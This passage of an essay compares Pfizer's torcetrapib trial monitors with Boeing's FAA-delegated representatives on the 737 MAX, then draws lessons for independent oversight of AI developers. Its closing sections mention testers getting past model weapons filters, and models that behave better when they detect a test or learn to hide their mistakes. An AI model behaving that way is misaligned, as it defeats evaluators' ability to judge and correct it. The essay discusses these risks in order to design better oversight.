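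Ellenberg describes such criteria as guidelines, since a committee may face an unforeseen danger, but she thinks members should apply them unless they have reason to question the balance of benefit and risk. A committee that ignores its criteria because it doubts the size of an effect should have asked for stricter ones at the start.

### Pfizer's torcetrapib trial

Torcetrapib raised HDL, often called good cholesterol, and Pfizer hoped the drug would prevent heart attacks. The company enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease in a trial. Half took torcetrapib with atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug that Pfizer sold as Lipitor, and half took atorvastatin alone. Pfizer planned to follow them for an average of four and a half years, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events*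 (2010).

Pfizer had invested nearly $1 billion in the drug and expected it to bring in several billion dollars a year. It needed the money because Lipitor, which had annual sales of $13 billion, would lose patent protection in 2010. *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (Berenson, 2006) describes how quickly the company abandoned the drug.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 30 November 2006 | Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, promotes the drug to investors |
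| Friday evening | The monitors call to recommend stopping the trial |
| Saturday, 7 a.m. | Pfizer's chief scientist hears the news |
| Saturday, 8 a.m. | Senior executives discuss it on a conference call |
| Saturday, before 11 a.m. | They decide to stop |
| Saturday afternoon | Pfizer begins telling about 100 hospitals and clinics |
| Saturday, after 9 p.m. | Pfizer announces the end of the drug's development |

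By then 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, against 51 in the other group. If the drug had made no difference, a gap at least that large among 133 deaths would have appeared less than 1% of the time. The committee could not have been nearly so sure earlier, because with a tenth as many deaths, say eight against five, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time.

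Two heart specialists, Gorm Boje Jensen and John Hampton, defended the committee for waiting. According to PharmaTimes' *Responsibilities weigh heavily on DSMBs* (2007), they argued that stopping without convincing evidence could have denied a useful drug to many more people. They also denied that the trial had caused 31 unnecessary deaths, since even a statistically significant gap can arise by chance. But if the harm is real, more patients may be harmed while a committee waits for the evidence to reach a formal threshold. If the gap had kept growing at the same rate until the planned end of the trial, roughly 60 more patients would have died.

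Kindler could promote the drug on Thursday in good faith because he did not know the results. *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (Medical Xpress, 2007) reports that the monitoring committee had told Pfizer a month earlier that it saw no reason to stop the trial. Pfizer's announcement (2006) quoted the chairman of the trial's steering committee, who called the monitors "the only body with access to the unblinded safety data". Pfizer's executives therefore had no chance to explain away a small excess of deaths as it grew.

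### Why a sponsor takes the advice

The committee could only recommend, and Pfizer's executives made the decision. But they had very little to gain by refusing. Pfizer could not sell torcetrapib in the United States without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which was very unlikely to approve a heart drug that increased deaths from heart disease. The FDA may ask for a committee's minutes after a trial ends, and the reason for a recommendation may require the sponsor to file a report, as Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials* explains. Pfizer also depended on outside doctors to give patients the drug, and they would have been very unlikely to continue if they had known about the deaths.

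Stopping early was also cheaper than stopping late. Berenson notes that Pfizer would avoid the kind of lawsuits Merck faced over Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew after years on the market because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Once the results were known, Pfizer's commercial interest and its patients' safety both favored stopping. The case is therefore weak evidence that a company will obey a committee when disobeying would be profitable, but much better evidence that independent control of the data can stop commercial pressure from delaying bad news.

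Other committees have been less independent. Ellenberg reports that the chair of the committee for one important Vioxx trial had substantial financial ties to the manufacturer. Committees can also face pressure that isn't commercial. Officials at the US government's heart institute, which funded a large set of trials on women's health, saw the secret results, refused to let the monitors meet alone and sometimes pressed for particular recommendations. Outside experts who rely on government research grants may be reluctant to resist such pressure. The institute later allowed private sessions.

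### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly it, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's staff. At Boeing these employees are called authorized representatives. Boeing pays them, and they act for the FAA when they judge whether a design meets the agency's rules.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure to compete with Airbus's fuel-efficient A320neo. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single external sensor. On both flights that crashed, the sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it.

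The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of what Boeing's representatives knew. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond within four seconds. Four of the representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

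In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed to the plan. In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS could malfunction if one sensor failed, and in 2016 a representative raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly. Boeing did not properly address those concerns, and they did not reach the FAA.

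In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who answered said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The programme's managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. After the first flight, Boeing rewarded the chief project engineer with restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule.

Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the survey does not prove that pressure caused any particular failure to report a problem to the FAA. Some representatives may have thought that pilots would cope, and not every such failure broke the FAA's rules. But a representative who did feel pressure had to report a problem against the wishes of the company that paid him, and the FAA often had no other way of learning about it.

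### The 135 days between the first crash and the grounding

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond to a malfunction and let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December, the agency's analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Nobody had set a level of risk that would automatically ground the aircraft, so officials had to decide whether the temporary measures were good enough.

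On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed and killed 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March, 135 days after the Lion Air crash. The FAA had the power to ground the aircraft throughout that time, but did not fully understand it. The officials who had let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual learned only after the Lion Air crash that Boeing had made the software more powerful.

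The FAA can also act quickly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 during an Alaska Airlines flight. Although nobody died, the agency grounded about 170 aircraft the next day. Officials had no new legal duty to do this, but they remembered what had happened the last time they waited.

### What Congress changed in 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the employees a manufacturer chooses to act on the FAA's behalf, and assign them advisers within the agency. The Act allows fines for managers who interfere with these employees' work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates the checks on a critical new feature, it must examine the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots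 will react. The Act also protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems.

Congress kept the delegation itself, partly because the FAA could not easily have hired enough engineers to do the work. Manufacturers still employ and pay the people who check their designs. In 2024 an expert panel required by the Act found that Boeing had reorganised to make retaliation harder, but that managers could still punish representatives through decisions about pay and layoffs.

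Congress also relaxed one of its own deadlines when it became expensive for a manufacturer. The Act gave manufacturers two years, until December 2022, before every newly certified airliner would need a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. The FAA had earlier excused the MAX from such a system, partly because of the expense. Two versions of Boeing's MAX were still awaiting certification at the deadline, and Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements. The compromise may have been sensible, since pilots would otherwise have had to switch between alert systems on similar aircraft.

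### What separated the two cases

Control of the data probably mattered most. If Pfizer's own scientists had been watching the deaths accumulate, they could honestly have attributed a count of eight against five to chance. A month later, with an investors' meeting coming up and $1 billion already spent, they could have asked for another month, and patients could have gone on taking the drug without anyone lying.

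If outside engineers had received every MAX simulator result directly, under a rule that Boeing must change the design when a test pilot took longer than four seconds to deal with a catastrophic fault, the 2012 test would have required a change six years before the first crash. Boeing had the measurement and the FAA had the standard, but nobody outside the company could compare them.

Both companies needed a regulator's approval. The FDA's power supported Pfizer's monitors, because Pfizer probably would not have won approval if it had ignored them. The FAA's power gave much less support to Boeing's representatives, partly because FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own technical experts at Boeing's request. In an FAA staff survey, 49% of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed.

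The fact that rivals faced the same rules explains less of the difference. Other drug companies also had to prove that their medicines were safe, so none could overtake Pfizer by skipping trials. But Airbus needed certification too, and Boeing still hurried. Equal rules stop a company from gaining an advantage by ignoring them, but it can still gain by getting through the process faster or asking for exceptions.

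Torcetrapib was also easier to stop because it was not yet on sale, whereas airlines had built schedules around the MAX, Boeing's best-selling jet. The case of Vioxx, which stayed on the market for about five years, suggests that drug companies also find it much harder to give up a product once it is on sale.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Pfizer's monitors could count deaths in two nearly identical groups, but AI developers and their critics have no similar agreed measure of harm. If a model gives a novice instructions for growing a dangerous virus, they need to know how much more likely an attack has become, and they can't observe the same world without the model. Anthropic's large controlled trial did not settle this, and waiting for enough deaths to settle it would defeat the purpose of oversight.

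Aviation is the more useful comparison because its engineers do not wait for crashes to judge safety. They agree on substitutes they can measure, such as a pilot's reaction time. AI companies could similarly agree to measure how many hours expert testers need to get past a model's weapons filters. But aviation's substitutes are based on decades of accident investigations, and nobody yet knows how well such a test predicts a catastrophe. A company could meet the agreed number of hours and still release a dangerous model, especially since a model, unlike a drug, may behave better when it detects a test.

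Pfizer also didn't need the results until the trial was over. An AI company's engineers need many of their test results every day to be able to repair a model that learns to hide its mistakes. METR's evaluators at Anthropic therefore mostly examine data that the company already has. An outside body could still keep some tests secret and run them itself before a launch, so that the company couldn't train its model to pass them and executives wouldn't learn early which results they would need to explain away.

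Another difference is that no frontier developer needs a regulator's approval before it sells a model in the United States or Europe, so a company that rejected its monitors' advice could launch the next day. Legislators could require approval without any scientific advance, but they would have to decide what developers must show about a model to get it.

### The five questions applied to both cases

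Members of a drug trial's committee normally lose no salary or shares if they recommend stopping, but they worry about lawsuits. Ellenberg points out that the sponsor's lawyers, who may defend them, have a duty to the sponsor first. Boeing's representatives, by contrast, risked their careers because they worked for the company whose schedule they would delay.

A sponsor usually chooses its committee and can reject its advice. Some experts have proposed that a public body choose the members instead, but Ellenberg doubts that one organisation could do this for every industry trial. Boeing's managers could overrule a representative's concerns more quietly, because a concern kept inside the company left no formal advice for outsiders to ask about. Members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release themselves, which gives them more formal power than trial committees or Boeing's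 representatives.

Only the monitors saw how the two groups of patients compared. Boeing controlled most of what the FAA knew about MCAS, and the 2020 Act now requires disclosure of such information.

A trial's stopping criteria create a strong expectation that the committee will act, but its members can depart from the criteria and the sponsor can refuse to stop the trial. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, asks researchers to state in advance who will see the interim results and who will make the final decision to stop the trial. After the Lion Air crash, no rule required Boeing or the FAA to ground the aircraft.

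Pfizer still had competitors, including Roche, which was developing a similar drug. But the monitors' advice did not depend on what competitors were doing, and no rival could sell its drug without its own evidence of safety. Boeing's managers felt competitive pressure from Airbus throughout, and they passed it on to the employees who were supposed to act for the FAA.
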